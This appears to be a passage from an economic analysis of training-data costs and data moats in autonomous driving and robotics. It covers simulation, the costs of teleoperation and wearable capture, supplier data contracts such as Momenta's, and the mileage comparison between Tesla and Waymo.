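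Specialized training still helps, but most of the ability measured by LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, was available to anyone who downloaded a public model. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2 after extra training on physical situations, while the best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 62.2.

### Does synthetic data lower the barrier to entry?

The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argued in 2024 that synthetic (computer-generated) data would disrupt established competitive advantages. A rival's private archive is less of an obstacle to a company that can generate the data it would otherwise have to collect. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, find the argument persuasive but add that synthetic data is only as good as the assumptions about the real world behind it. A simulator may need little or no collected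 data if those assumptions are reliable, as with the rules of a game or the law of gravity. Wrong assumptions can make the output misleading even if it is based directly on real recordings.

That condition helps explain why simulation has gone further toward replacing private data for robots than for cars. Physics largely determines whether a gripper will lift a bottle, and InternData-A1 matched a private collection without using any robot recordings. A driving simulator also has to model behavior that physics doesn't predict, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the curb. It has to learn that behavior from real traffic or rely on simple rules, and *SIMSCALE* acknowledges that its rule-based traffic limits the variety of its scenes.

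The counterargument is that synthetic data will strengthen the companies with the largest fleets, because they will build the best simulators. Waymo is the best example, since it has both the sensor recordings to adapt Genie 3 and the road miles to check the results. *SIMSCALE* also supports this argument, because it uses a fixed ratio of simulated to real scenes, so more recordings produce more simulations.

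Nobody has shown that Waymo's simulator produces a safer car than a simulator built from less data, and a company can build a useful simulator without a large fleet. NVIDIA, which does not run a robotaxi service, released AlpaSim with more than 900 reconstructed scenes and had published over 1,500 by August 2026. A new entrant can use these scenes to find many of its car's mistakes before driving far on public roads, but it still has to test on those roads whether real people behave like the simulated ones.

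## What companies spend to collect sensor data

A developer that cannot download or simulate the recordings it needs has to collect or buy them. An hour of training data costs more than an hour of recording, because companies throw away much of what they record and have to process the rest.

### From the camera to the training set

A car's cameras run whenever it is moving, so onboard software has to filter what is saved. It might keep the seconds around a hard stop or a driver's intervention, or the disagreements that Tesla's shadow mode flags. Companies that pay people to record give them set tasks and reject footage that breaks the rules. Yi (易, 2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article on paid data collectors, describes recording about 30 minutes of table-wiping and other chores for the Chinese supplier Mifeng, which accepted just over 20 minutes.

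Companies then need to upload and store the saved recordings. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Tracking Matters*, a vendor's guide, estimates that three cameras produce about 2 gigabytes of raw data in five minutes and that cloud storage costs about 2 cents per gigabyte a month. At those rates, an hour of recording takes up 24 gigabytes and costs 48 cents a month to store.

Next, the developer marks where each action starts and ends, labels it as a success or failure, and matches the images to the robot's movements. For video of people, the developer must also estimate the position of their hands. Footage from streets and homes shows faces, license plates and private papers, which the developer should blur or cut. This work can cost far more than filming. According to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), an unnamed expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk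 that preparing an hour of footage for robot training costs 500 to 700 yuan, compared with about 100 yuan to capture it. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is $71 to $100 for processing and about $14 for capture.

Some of these costs are fixed. Designing a recording device and writing the software that selects and processes clips cost about the same for 1,000 hours of data as for a million. Spending on wages, storage and quality checks grows with each hour. A large collector therefore has an advantage even if its competitors pay the same wages. A $20 million processing system adds $200 to the cost of each hour for a company with 100,000 hours, but only $2 for a company with 10 million.

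### Miles driven and miles kept

Tesla's more than 7 million customer cars drive about 1 billion miles a month, according to Asplund's investor analysis, *Booking.com of robotaxi*. At 30 miles an hour, that is 33 million hours of driving. If every hour produced 24 gigabytes of data, each car would have to upload more than 100 gigabytes a month, and storing one month's data would cost $16 million a month. If Tesla kept everything, the storage bill would reach $192 million a month after a year. Better compression would reduce these figures, but most of the footage would still be of uneventful driving.

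DoNews' *从自动驾驶到物理AI，Momenta 在下多大一盘棋？* (2026) reports that Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, distilled more than 12 billion kilometers of driving into 100 million clips for pretraining. If each clip lasts 20 seconds, they total about 556,000 hours, not much more than the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Momenta would have kept about 1 kilometer in every 450. Total mileage therefore indicates how many situations a company had to choose from, but is a poor guide to how much data it trained on.

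### Test fleets and customer cars

The price of a car and a driver's wage give a rough hourly cost for each car in a dedicated test fleet. Asplund puts the cost of one of Waymo's Jaguars at about $175,000, which is $17.50 an hour over five years of 2,000 hours each. Adding an assumed $30 an hour for the driver brings the total to $47.50 an hour, before electricity, insurance and repairs.

At that rate, repeating the 447,000 hours in Waymo's study would cost about $21 million, or $3.80 a mile at those cars' low average speed of 12.5 miles an hour. Using Baidu's RT6 robotaxi, which costs $28,000 to $30,000, would cut the vehicle's share to about $3 an hour but leave the driver's wage unchanged.

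A well-funded newcomer can afford that much ordinary driving, but not enough to search for rare events in the same way. Driving 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour would cost about $16 billion at the same hourly rate. Robotaxis can recover some of the expense from fares, and Asplund estimates that each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars brings in about $130,000 a year. Waymo still spends over $5 billion a year more than it earns.

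Collecting data from customer cars costs the maker much less, because the owners pay for the vehicle and the energy and do the driving, and the cameras are already installed for driver assistance. If Tesla kept 1 mile in 450, as in the Momenta example, it would add about 74,000 hours of data a month, and storing them would cost around $36,000 a month. Transmission, processing and staff would cost extra. A company that kept the same fraction of its test fleet's miles would spend more than $21,000 on driving for each hour it kept.

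That is a much bigger advantage than the saving on ordinary driving, but it depends on the selection software, because an event that isn't saved can't be recovered later. A test fleet can also carry lidar and other sensors that would be too expensive for most customers' cars.

### Paying someone to steer a robot

Yi found in November 2026 that teleoperation recordings sell for about 500 to 1,000 yuan ($71 to $143) an hour in China. In Lichtenberg's article, Goldberg says that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. The actual yield is probably lower, because operators spend much of a shift resetting objects and repeating failed attempts.

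*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside China's Machine, uses figures for the Chinese robot maker AgiBot to estimate how much data a robot produces per day. The million demonstrations in AgiBot World last 10.7 seconds on average. In June 2025, a reporter watched one station record about 200 demonstrations in a day, or about 36 minutes of data. But the whole facility had produced just over a million demonstrations in about nine months. Spread over 100 robots, that averages only 6.6 minutes of data per robot per day.

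The newsletter combines these yields with operator pay of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and a robot that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years. The robot's price is the 2025 average for humanoids made by Leju, another Chinese company.

| | Busy station | Facility average |
|---|---|---|
| Usable data per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Labor per hour of data | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
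| Robot per hour of data | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total per hour of data | about 740–890 yuan | about 3,990–4,800 yuan |

Neither total includes premises, labeling or quality checks. At the facility's average yield, a seller would lose money on every hour. The lower yield could be wrong, since it assumes the million demonstrations were nearly everything the facility had recorded. But a remark by Mifeng's chairman, Yao Maoqing, also suggests a low yield. According to Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026), he said collecting tens of thousands of hours of robot data could take thousands of robots six months. If 2,000 robots produced 40,000 hours in that time, each would average less than seven minutes a day.

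American labor costs more. Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* estimates that operators and supervision cost $800 to $1,200 for 500 usable demonstrations, after discarding 20 to 30 percent of attempts. If each demonstration lasts 30 seconds, that is $192 to $288 per hour of data, excluding the cost of the robot. Less skilled work pays less, such as a $20-an-hour job guiding four-legged robots through San Francisco that required no robotics experience (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*).

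### Paying someone to wear a camera

Wearable capture saves most on equipment. *AoE* (2026), a proposal by Ant Group researchers to record with smartphones, puts the cost of equipping one person at more than $50,000 for teleoperation, more than $2,000 for headsets or motion-capture gloves, and $300 to $800 for hand-held grippers. For the price of one teleoperation station, a company could equip more than 60 people with grippers.

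Pay can be very low when people record work they would be doing anyway. Yi describes a sewing-machine operator whose factory pays an extra 10 yuan ($1.40) an hour for wearing a head camera. Mifeng's crowdsourcing platform pays 20 yuan for each hour of recording it accepts, plus a bonus of up to 25 yuan for people who record enough in a day. Renting the recording device costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so someone on the basic rate may need one or two accepted hours to cover the rent.

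The finished recordings sell for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour ($14 to $43), which is less than the figure of 500 to 700 yuan for processing alone. The two figures probably describe different products. Some buyers want plain video for pretraining, while others order precise hand movements for a particular robot. EconoTimes reports that data made to one customer's specifications is hard to resell, so that customer may have to pay the full cost.

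### Generalist's collection network

Generalist's GEN-0 announcement describes the equipment behind its data collection in unusual detail. In November 2025, the company was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week from thousands of recording devices and robots around the world. It built its own upload machines, had dedicated internet lines laid, and contracted with several cloud providers. About 10,000 processor cores handled the incoming data.

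Generalist says it compressed dozens of petabytes of data. If that means 24 petabytes for its 270,000 hours, each hour took up about 90 gigabytes before compression. Sending 10,000 such hours a week would require a continuous rate of about 12 gigabits per second, which explains the need for dedicated lines. Generalist's training system could read nearly seven years of recordings in a day, so reading the whole collection would take four or five days.

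By April 2026 the collection had grown to more than 500,000 hours, an average increase of at least 10,000 hours a week. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports that the company had designed new hardware and shipped thousands of robot hands to new regions to record activities specific to those regions. Some of the company's recordings came from outside suppliers. A rival could hire similar firms, but it would still need a system to receive, check and compare their recordings.

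### Robot training centers

China has made this kind of collection a public project. More than 70 robot training centers were operating by the end of June 2026, and another 46 were planned or under construction, according to a government-affiliated research academy that TechNode cites. Emirates 24/7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* reports that the country's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more centers.

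*Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026) reports that one of the largest teleoperation centers, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, had nearly 200 human trainers and 100 humanoid robots in April 2026. The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes 16 full-scale replicas of workplaces and homes there. At a smaller center in Shandong, 33 people operate 31 robots. Adding robots means adding about as many workers, so the hourly cost of teleoperation falls little as operations grow.

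Public money reaches robot makers through these centers. Data-collection buyers accounted for 45 percent of Leju's revenue from its main humanoid in 2025, and those it named included city development companies and a state research institute. This spending could lower the cost of entry if the centers sell their recordings widely, but it could also pay for a lot of repetitive data. Operators in Shandong repeat a sequence more than 1,000 times in one setting, whereas Lin and colleagues found little benefit after about 50 demonstrations in the same place.

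In the United States, start-ups do similar work themselves. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator, Fernando Flores, who may spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. The robot company Figure also crowdsources data through an app, launched in August 2026, that pays people to film chores. By October, users in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million videos.

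The largest targets depend on cameras rather than robots. JD.com plans to recruit up to 600,000 people to meet its target of 10 million hours, an average of about 17 hours each. An unnamed robot company told DoNews that it had hired several thousand collectors and aimed to record 1 million hours in 2026, then more than 10 million in 2027. Mifeng reached its first million hours about six months after its founding.

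### What it would cost to replace half a million hours

At $50 an hour, 500,000 hours of manipulation data cost $25 million to collect. The table repeats this calculation with the prices and estimates above. The last column compares each total with the nearly $12 billion that venture investors had put into humanoid start-ups in 2026 by late November. Lichtenberg cites that figure from the data firm Dealroom.

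| Method | Cost per hour | Date of figure | 500,000 hours | Share of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable capture in China, market price | $14–43 | November 2026 | $7–21 million | 0.06–0.2% |
| Example price | $50 | – | $25 million | 0.2% |
| Wearable capture with full processing | $86–114 | October 2026 | $43–57 million | 0.4–0.5% |
| Teleoperation in China, market price | $71–143 | November 2026 | $36–71 million | 0.3–0.6% |
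| Teleoperation in the United States, labor only | $192–288 | 2026 | $96–144 million | 0.8–1.2% |
| Teleoperation in China, estimated cost | $106–686 | July 2026 | $53–343 million | 0.4–2.9% |

The industry could afford any of these costs, but the difference between methods matters much more to a single start-up. Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026, according to *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026). The $25 million example would use 6 percent of that, while the highest teleoperation estimate would use 86 percent.

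Poor data can also greatly increase the cost of a purchase. If only 10 to 20 percent of the recordings are usable, as in the industry story that Yao confirmed, a buyer paying $50 per recorded hour would have to spend $125 million to $250 million to get 500,000 usable hours. Storing those usable hours adds relatively little, about $2.9 million a year at 24 gigabytes per hour. These totals exclude the cost of designing devices, building the processing system and training the model.

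Yi reports that GR00T 2, NVIDIA's newest robot model (released in November 2026), used more than 400,000 hours of first-person human video. Adding all of it raised average progress on 72 tasks from 50 to 70 percent. As a rough estimate, at $50 an hour, the video would have cost about $20 million, or $1 million for each percentage point gained.

### Time, organization and access

A company with enough money can collect human video quickly with wearable devices, but a large archive of robot recordings is much harder to replace. Mifeng had produced 20,000 wearable devices by August 2026. A company that got one accepted hour a day from each of that many devices would collect 500,000 hours in 25 days. With 1,000 teleoperated robots, collecting the same amount would take more than two years at the busy station's rate and more than 12 years at AgiBot's facility average.

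Newcomers can also pay another company to collect the data. *对话Maxinsights* (TMTPost, 钛媒体) reports that Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that sells recordings of everyday chores, increased its annualized revenue from $1 million to $250 million in a year. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, which pays gig workers to film themselves, says its customers include three frontier AI labs. A manager at a Chinese data-collection business told Yi that a business that only recruits people to record is easy to start and has little protection from competitors.

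Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) argues that money alone can't solve the problem, because companies also struggle with quality and common standards. This argument is more convincing for choosing and processing data than for collecting it. Buyers need tests like Generalist's comparison of suppliers to know which recordings to order.

Access to real workplaces is harder to buy in bulk. *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that, according to robot makers, collection centers lack the complexity of real factories. The sewing factory Yi describes shows that an employer may let a data company in for very little money, but one with secret processes or anxious customers could refuse any offer. Homes are easier to access because a supplier needs only one household's consent at a time. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes,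 Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) describes workers in India who earn money by filming their daily chores.

Recordings of robots failing at real jobs may be the hardest to buy. DoNews reports that some companies pay one and a half times the normal price for data in which a robot tries a task, fails and is corrected by a person. In the same article, Luo Jianlan of AgiBot argues that the first teams to put robots to work in shops and warehouses, and improve them with the resulting data, will gain a lasting lead. A newcomer can pay for staged failures, but it can't learn which failures matter in a customer's warehouse until the customer lets it run robots there.

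## Data collected through carmakers, fleets and other customers

A company that makes no cars and runs no warehouses can still collect data from both by selling a system to companies that do. The customer gets software that would take it years to develop, and the supplier gets both payment and recordings from machines that others bought and operate. Momenta (2021), a Chinese supplier of driving software, put the cost of data from production cars at zero in a presentation to a mapping-standards group.

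Momenta could not have paid for the same driving itself. At the test-fleet rate of $47.50 an hour and an average of 30 miles an hour, driving 12 billion kilometers would cost about $12 billion. Momenta spent 4.66 billion yuan, less than $700 million, on all its research and development from 2023 to 2025.

### What the contract has to allow

The supplier's advantage depends on its contracts, particularly on who holds a copy of the recordings and what each side may do with them. These terms matter more than legal ownership because data can be copied. For example, a carmaker can own every recording from its cars and still let a supplier train on them. A supplier can also own recordings that it has promised to use for only one customer.

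Suppose a supplier serves five carmakers, and each provides a fifth of the supplier's recordings. The table uses the scaling law and the two illustrative exponents from earlier sections to compare a model trained under each arrangement with one trained on all the recordings.

| Arrangement | Share of recordings used | Extra error, α = 0.1 | Extra error, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all five carmakers' recordings | 100% | 0% | 0% |
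| One carmaker leaves and the supplier deletes its recordings | 80% | 2% | 7% |
| The supplier has to train a separate model for each carmaker | 20% | 17% | 62% |
| A carmaker leaves and trains alone on its own recordings | 20% | 17% | 62% |

The right to use one customer's recordings for the others is worth far more to a supplier than the right to keep them after a contract ends. Without the right to pool recordings, a supplier with five customers has five small datasets, and its models are no better than those each carmaker could train alone. Pooling gives each carmaker a model trained on five times as much data as its own cars supply, but carmakers also have a reason to refuse, since it improves their competitors' cars too.

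Deletion also does less immediate harm than the table suggests. A model already trained on the recordings still works after the supplier deletes them, unless the contract requires the supplier to retrain it. The harm comes when the supplier has to train its next model without them. By then, the departed carmaker's new cars will also have stopped sending data, which may matter more than the deletion if recordings become outdated quickly.

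Either the supplier or the carmaker can have exclusive rights to the data. If the carmaker may give the same recordings to a second supplier, the first has no data that its rival lacks. If the carmaker keeps no usable copy, it has to collect data again when it wants to build its own system. Keeping a copy lets it replace its supplier sooner, though the last row of the table shows why it might still prefer to buy.

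Access to a car's data also depends on who controls the connection through which the car sends it. CLEPA's *Access to in vehicle data* (2022), a position paper from the European association of car suppliers, warns that a privileged position in this data stream can limit or exclude other companies. Suppliers have an interest in weakening carmakers' control, but the technical point is sound, because a right to recordings is worth little if the carmaker runs the servers and decides what to upload. Rights can come from law as well as contracts. EU guidance published on EUR-Lex explains that the Data Act gives users of connected vehicles rights of their own.

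### Momenta's prospectus

Momenta is the best current test of this bargain because it had to publish its accounts before it listed in Hong Kong on July 8, 2026. By the end of February, it had agreements with 24 carmakers and its systems were in more than 733,000 cars, according to 虎嗅网's *Momenta通过上市聆讯，首度披露财务数据* (2026), an article on the prospectus. Ford signed in February, and Momenta's customers then included nine of the world's ten largest car groups. By the end of June, the totals had risen to 26 carmakers and more than 1 million cars, according to 凤凰网's *Momenta上市后首份半年报* (2026).

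Momenta's main product is city navigation on autopilot (city NOA), which follows a route through city streets while the driver supervises. The company describes its business as a flywheel, meaning a data feedback loop. It also uses recordings from carmakers' cars to develop robotaxis. According to DoNews' *Momenta招股书拆解* (2026), both businesses share core algorithms, so data from ordinary cars can train the driverless system directly.

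Sources differ on how much driving this involves. Yicai Global's *Major NOA Supplier Momenta Files for Hong Kong IPO* gives more than 120 billion kilometers, while 虎嗅网 gives more than 12 billion. The larger figure would average over 160,000 kilometers per car across the 733,000 cars, which is impossible for a fleet of mostly recent models. The smaller figure is about 16,000 kilometers per car, roughly a year's driving.

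Momenta kept 100 million clips from this driving, an average of about 100 for each of its million cars. At the 20 seconds per clip assumed earlier, that is around half an hour of training data per car. A carmaker with 50,000 equipped cars would account for about 5 percent of the collection, so it would gain much more than it gave up by joining the pool.

Momenta has grown quickly and nearly stopped losing money on its operations, according to its accounts. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *Momenta交出上市后首份中报* (2026), an analysis of the company's first results since listing.

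| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, million yuan | 743 | 1,325 | 2,413 | 1,602 |
| Gross margin | 17.5% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Research and development, million yuan | 1,281 | 1,508 | 1,869 | 1,163 |
| Net loss, million yuan | 2,570 | 3,206 | 3,458 | 16,537 |
| Adjusted loss, million yuan | 1,093 | 959 | 303 | 14 |
| Revenue from the largest customers | 86.7% (five) | 78.3% (five) | 62.6% (five) | 59.9% (four) |

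Momenta's large net loss in 2026 is mostly an accounting effect. Early investors held preferred shares that the company had to record as a liability, so its reported loss grew as it became more valuable. The resulting charge was 16.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and ended when the shares converted at the listing. The adjusted loss excludes this charge, share-based pay and, in 2026, the costs of the listing.

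Carmakers pay Momenta to adapt its system to each new model, then pay a license fee for every car they sell with it. License fees rose from 23 million yuan in 2023 to 968 million in 2025, or from 3 to 40 percent of revenue. An extra license costs Momenta almost nothing, which is why its gross margin rose so fast. In the first half of 2026, it earned 607 million yuan in license fees and added about 321,000 cars, so it received roughly 1,900 yuan ($270) per car. After that single payment, the car can keep supplying recordings for years.

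This growth is consistent with a data feedback loop but doesn't prove one exists. The number of car models in production with Momenta's system rose from 8 at the end of 2023 to 68 two years later, according to 网易's *Momenta’s IPO*, largely because carmakers finished projects they had already ordered. In Momenta's own tests, its newest model, R7, performed up to about 25 times better than its predecessor in certain safety situations. But R7 also learned by trial and error in simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recordings and how much from the new training method.

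Development fees still brought in more than 60 percent of Momenta's revenue in the first half of 2026. Momenta would need to do much less development work if its recordings had taught its software to drive any car anywhere. In *Momenta's insights on ADAS and robo-taxi development*, an interview with S&P Global, the company says it adapts its system to new markets with local training data. Its Chinese recordings therefore give it a head start in Germany, but it still needs local data to finish the product, and a European rival that already has such data could be ahead of it there.

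The benefit for robotaxis is even less certain. Momenta had only 31 robotaxis in operation in 2025, too few to show whether recordings from supervised driving can make a car safe without a driver.

### How large is Momenta's lead?

According to a market study by the consultancy CIC, cited in the prospectus, Momenta had 64.5 percent of city NOA sales by independent suppliers in China from March 2025 to February 2026. The next two suppliers had 14.5 and 7.1 percent. DoNews points out that this market excludes carmakers' in-house systems and the combined hardware and software that Huawei and Horizon Robotics sell. Momenta's share is 27.4 percent in a broader market that also includes highway systems from independent suppliers.

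Gasgoo's *Momenta Hong Kong IPO* puts Momenta's share of China's city NOA market, counting in-house systems, at about 30 percent in April 2026. Huawei and Momenta together had 72.8 percent, so Huawei had about 43 percent.

The 30 percent figure is more useful for judging a data advantage. Momenta's data would protect it from small independent suppliers, which have few cars to learn from. It would offer less protection from Huawei and the largest carmakers, which have their own fleets and are the most likely to take Momenta's customers.

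### When the customer is also a rival

Momenta acknowledges in its prospectus that carmakers may develop or expand their own automated-driving systems and that it lacks bargaining power, DoNews reports. BYD, one of its largest customers, already has an in-house system, God's Eye. 钛媒体's *Momenta上市前夜* reports that the main Chinese carmakers hedge by buying from Momenta so that new models arrive on time, building up their own teams, and running competing suppliers' systems against each other to lower the price.

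凤凰网 reports that leading carmakers have assembled teams of thousands of people to develop their own systems, partly to keep control of their core data. If those carmakers retain copies of what their cars record, every car sold with Momenta's software also gives them data they can use to develop a replacement.

Momenta's value therefore depends heavily on the terms of its data rights. 虎嗅网 and DoNews go through the prospectus in detail, but neither reports who owns the recordings, whether carmakers keep copies or what happens to the data when a contract ends. At least some contracts must allow pooling, though, because Momenta trains one model on recordings from its customers' cars and offers that model to all of them. Pooling was by far the most valuable right in the five-carmaker example.

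Losing a large customer would probably hurt Momenta's finances before it hurt its software. The largest customer paid 306 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 19 percent of revenue. Without that customer, and with no other spending cut, Momenta's adjusted loss would have been about 240 million yuan instead of 14 million, assuming the customer was as profitable as the average. If the same customer supplied 19 percent of the recordings and Momenta had to delete them, its software's error would rise by about 2 percent with α = 0.1 or 7 percent with α = 0.3. The lost revenue could eventually slow technical progress too, because revenue pays for computing and engineers.

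Momenta has tried to tie carmakers to it by selling them shares. General Motors, Toyota, Mercedes-Benz and SAIC are investors and major customers, and Mercedes-Benz also bought shares in the Hong Kong offering, according to *Chinese self-driving firm Momenta eyes US$750m in Hong Kong IPO* (Qi, 2026). The Bamboo Works' *Momenta approved for U.S. listing*, written before the company chose Hong Kong, noted that such partners can supply revenue and data. It also reported that few had yet used Momenta's technology in mass-produced cars, but many more have done so since.

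A shareholding gives a carmaker part of the profit its recordings help create, which makes it more willing to share them. But a small stake is unlikely to stop a carmaker from switching to its own system if it expects that system to be better or cheaper, because the stake will rarely be worth more than the savings on millions of cars. Momenta's gross margin was still rising in 2026, so carmakers have not yet bargained its prices down very far. That margin is also the amount they could save by doing the work themselves.

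### Mobileye's older bargain

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of cameras and chips for driver assistance, made a similar arrangement almost a decade earlier. In 2017, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to let it collect road data from their cars. Software in each car identified lane markings, signs and other landmarks and sent a short description of them to Mobileye, which combined the descriptions from different cars into a detailed map.

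Mobileye said these descriptions took up about 10 kilobytes per kilometer. The three-camera robot recordings in the cost estimates would take up about 500 megabytes per kilometer at 30 miles an hour, or 50,000 times as much. The descriptions were small enough for carmakers to send cheaply over an ordinary mobile connection, and carmakers did not have to hand over video of their customers' trips. But without the video, Mobileye could not train a new model years later on what the cameras had seen, so it had to build its video library in other ways.

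The arrangement did not stop customers from leaving. In 2022, BMW chose the chipmaker Qualcomm to help develop its next driver-assistance systems, even though BMW cars had been supplying Mobileye with map data. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, had used Mobileye's most advanced driver-assistance system but switched to an in-house system on new models in 2024. Tesla had already replaced Mobileye with its own software after the two companies fell out in 2016.

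Other customers stayed or bought more. In 2024, Volkswagen Group chose Mobileye's advanced systems for future Audi, Bentley, Lamborghini and Porsche models. Mobileye shipped about 29 million chips that year, most of them for basic functions such as emergency braking. Its revenue fell from $2.08 billion in 2023 to $1.65 billion in 2024, which the company attributed mainly to customers using up stockpiled chips, so the fall is poor evidence of lost market share.

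Mobileye's experience suggests that customer data helps a supplier most where carmakers want a cheap, proven part, and less where they think the software is why people will choose their car. Carmakers in China clearly see city driving assistance in the second way. Momenta has one advantage that Mobileye lacked, because it keeps clips of real driving that it can use to train new kinds of model, but its customers may be able to do the same with their own copies.

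### Uber's shared library

Uber can benefit from giving driving data away because it sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now offers rides in other companies' robotaxis. In January 2026, it launched AV Labs, a division that collects data for those partners. Uber plans to use 500 cars with sensors to record 2 million miles of driving a month and add the recordings to a library that the partners share.

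At that pace, the cars would cover the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study in less than three months. At the same test-fleet rate of $47.50 an hour, a year of driving would cost between about $38 million, if the cars averaged 30 miles an hour, and $91 million, if they averaged 12.5. Uber, which had revenue of about $44 billion in 2024, can easily afford that, but a small robotaxi developer might not be able to.

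A shared library helps the partner with the least data most. If one partner has 200 million miles of its own recordings, another has 1 million, and both gain Uber's 24 million over a year, the first partner's lead shrinks from 200 times as much data to about 9 times. With α = 0.1, the second partner's error goes from 70 percent higher than the first's to about 25 percent higher. This assumes that Uber's recordings are as useful to each partner as its own. They will be less useful to a partner whose cars have different cameras from Uber's or carry them at a different height.

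The library would help much less with rare situations. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about twice a year in Uber's recordings. A million customer cars, each driving 1,000 miles a month, would encounter it 100 times a month, although their software would have to recognize and save it. Uber can partly make up for its smaller fleet by choosing where to drive, since its trip records show which pickup points, airports and junctions robotaxis will have to handle most often.

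Uber also plans to test partners' software against real trips. As with Tesla's shadow mode, Uber can flag the moments when the software would have acted differently from the human driver. The partner gets a list of possible mistakes without putting its own car on the road. But this is an open-loop test, so it can't show whether the software would have recovered from its own error, and some disagreements are between two safe ways to drive.

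These tests could be more valuable to Uber than the recordings. If several partners' systems process the same trips, Uber can learn which one handles rain, night driving or a particular city best, while each partner sees only its own results. Uber could use that knowledge to decide which robotaxi to send each customer and how much to pay each partner.

Uber gains most if no partner dominates. A company with the only safe robotaxi could demand most of the fare or move Uber's customers to its own app. Waymo already runs such an app in some cities while offering rides through Uber in others. If five companies have cars of similar quality, each needs Uber's customers more than Uber needs any one of them. Uber can therefore have good reason to pay for data and give it to partners for free, to protect its share of the fare.

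For the same reason, the strongest partner has little incentive to add its own recordings to a library that helps its competitors catch up, as Tong and Manea's model of data sharing predicts. The library may therefore consist largely of what Uber's cars collect. The 500 cars and 2 million miles a month are also targets, not recordings that partners have already used. To establish that sharing changes competition, Uber would need to show that partners who train on the library improve faster than they would have on their own data, and that they narrow the leader's advantage.

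### Dexory's view inside the warehouse

Dexory collects data inside its customers' warehouses. Its co-founder Oana Jinga credits the company's growth to data that no one else has. Dexory's tall mobile robots drive along the aisles and scan the racks. Its software compares the scans with the customer's stock records and reports missing pallets, misplaced goods and empty spaces.

Comparing scans with stock records also produces training data at little extra cost. When the two disagree, a worker checks which is right. A rival can photograph pallets in a test warehouse, but it would have to stage the errors and would not know how often each kind occurs in practice.

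Much of Dexory's data loses its value quickly, because a scan of yesterday's stock is of little use once workers have moved the pallets. The history of how one warehouse operates stays useful, as does the ability to read damaged labels or judge how full a shelf is. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, better label reading is across-user learning, while the history of one warehouse is within-user learning, which helps Dexory keep that customer but not win others.

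Dexory's access is also less exclusive than Jinga's phrase suggests. A warehouse operator can let another company scan the same racks, and drone companies such as Gather AI already sell automated stock counts. A customer that owns its scan history could give it to a new supplier, making it much easier to switch. Because warehouse operators compete with each other, they may forbid Dexory to use their stock patterns to advise other customers, even if they let it train its label reader on their images.

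Dexory has one advantage over Momenta in that its customers are less likely to develop the technology themselves. A carmaker may regard driving software as part of its own product and hire thousands of engineers to develop it. A warehouse operator sells storage and delivery, so it has much less reason to build a scanning robot, and Dexory's main threat is another supplier.

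## The driving record of Tesla, Waymo and later entrants

Waymo offered driverless service years before Tesla, even though Tesla's cars have covered far more miles overall than any other company's. In the figures available by late October 2026, Waymo still drove about seven times as many driverless miles a week as Tesla. The two companies also differ in their sensors, spending, attitude to risk and dealings with regulators, so this comparison can't show how much a mile of data is worth. But it is evidence against the simplest form of the moat argument, which is that the company with the most miles will be first to offer driverless service.

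### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026, after NVIDIA promoted its driving software for carmakers, Tesla's supporters replied that NVIDIA would be far behind in real-world training. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving takes roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* puts Tesla's total at the time at nearly 7.3 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, so Musk's figure was a target for Tesla as well as a barrier to its rivals. He had earlier suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

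CleanTechnica asked what kind of miles Musk meant. Many were driven with older, much worse versions of the software, and the number needed might depend on the weather, the sensors and where the miles are driven.

Not every safe driverless service needs 10 billion road miles first. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and about one more year to drive the next 10 million, reaching 20 million by early 2020. Later that year, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, with about one five-hundredth of the miles that Musk has since called necessary. Wide suburban streets in a dry climate are easier to drive than the United States as a whole, so a car that has to work everywhere with cameras alone may well need far more miles than Waymo did.

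Tesla passed the 10-billion-mile mark in early May, when Carscoops reported 10.03 billion supervised miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities, with another 29 million added every day. This did not bring driverless operation to customers' cars. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla was promising it for the following year. Tesla's robotaxis expanded quickly after May, but the overall timing does not fit Musk's claim, because Tesla had started removing safety monitors from its Austin cars in January, when it was almost 3 billion miles short of the mark.

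### Two very different totals

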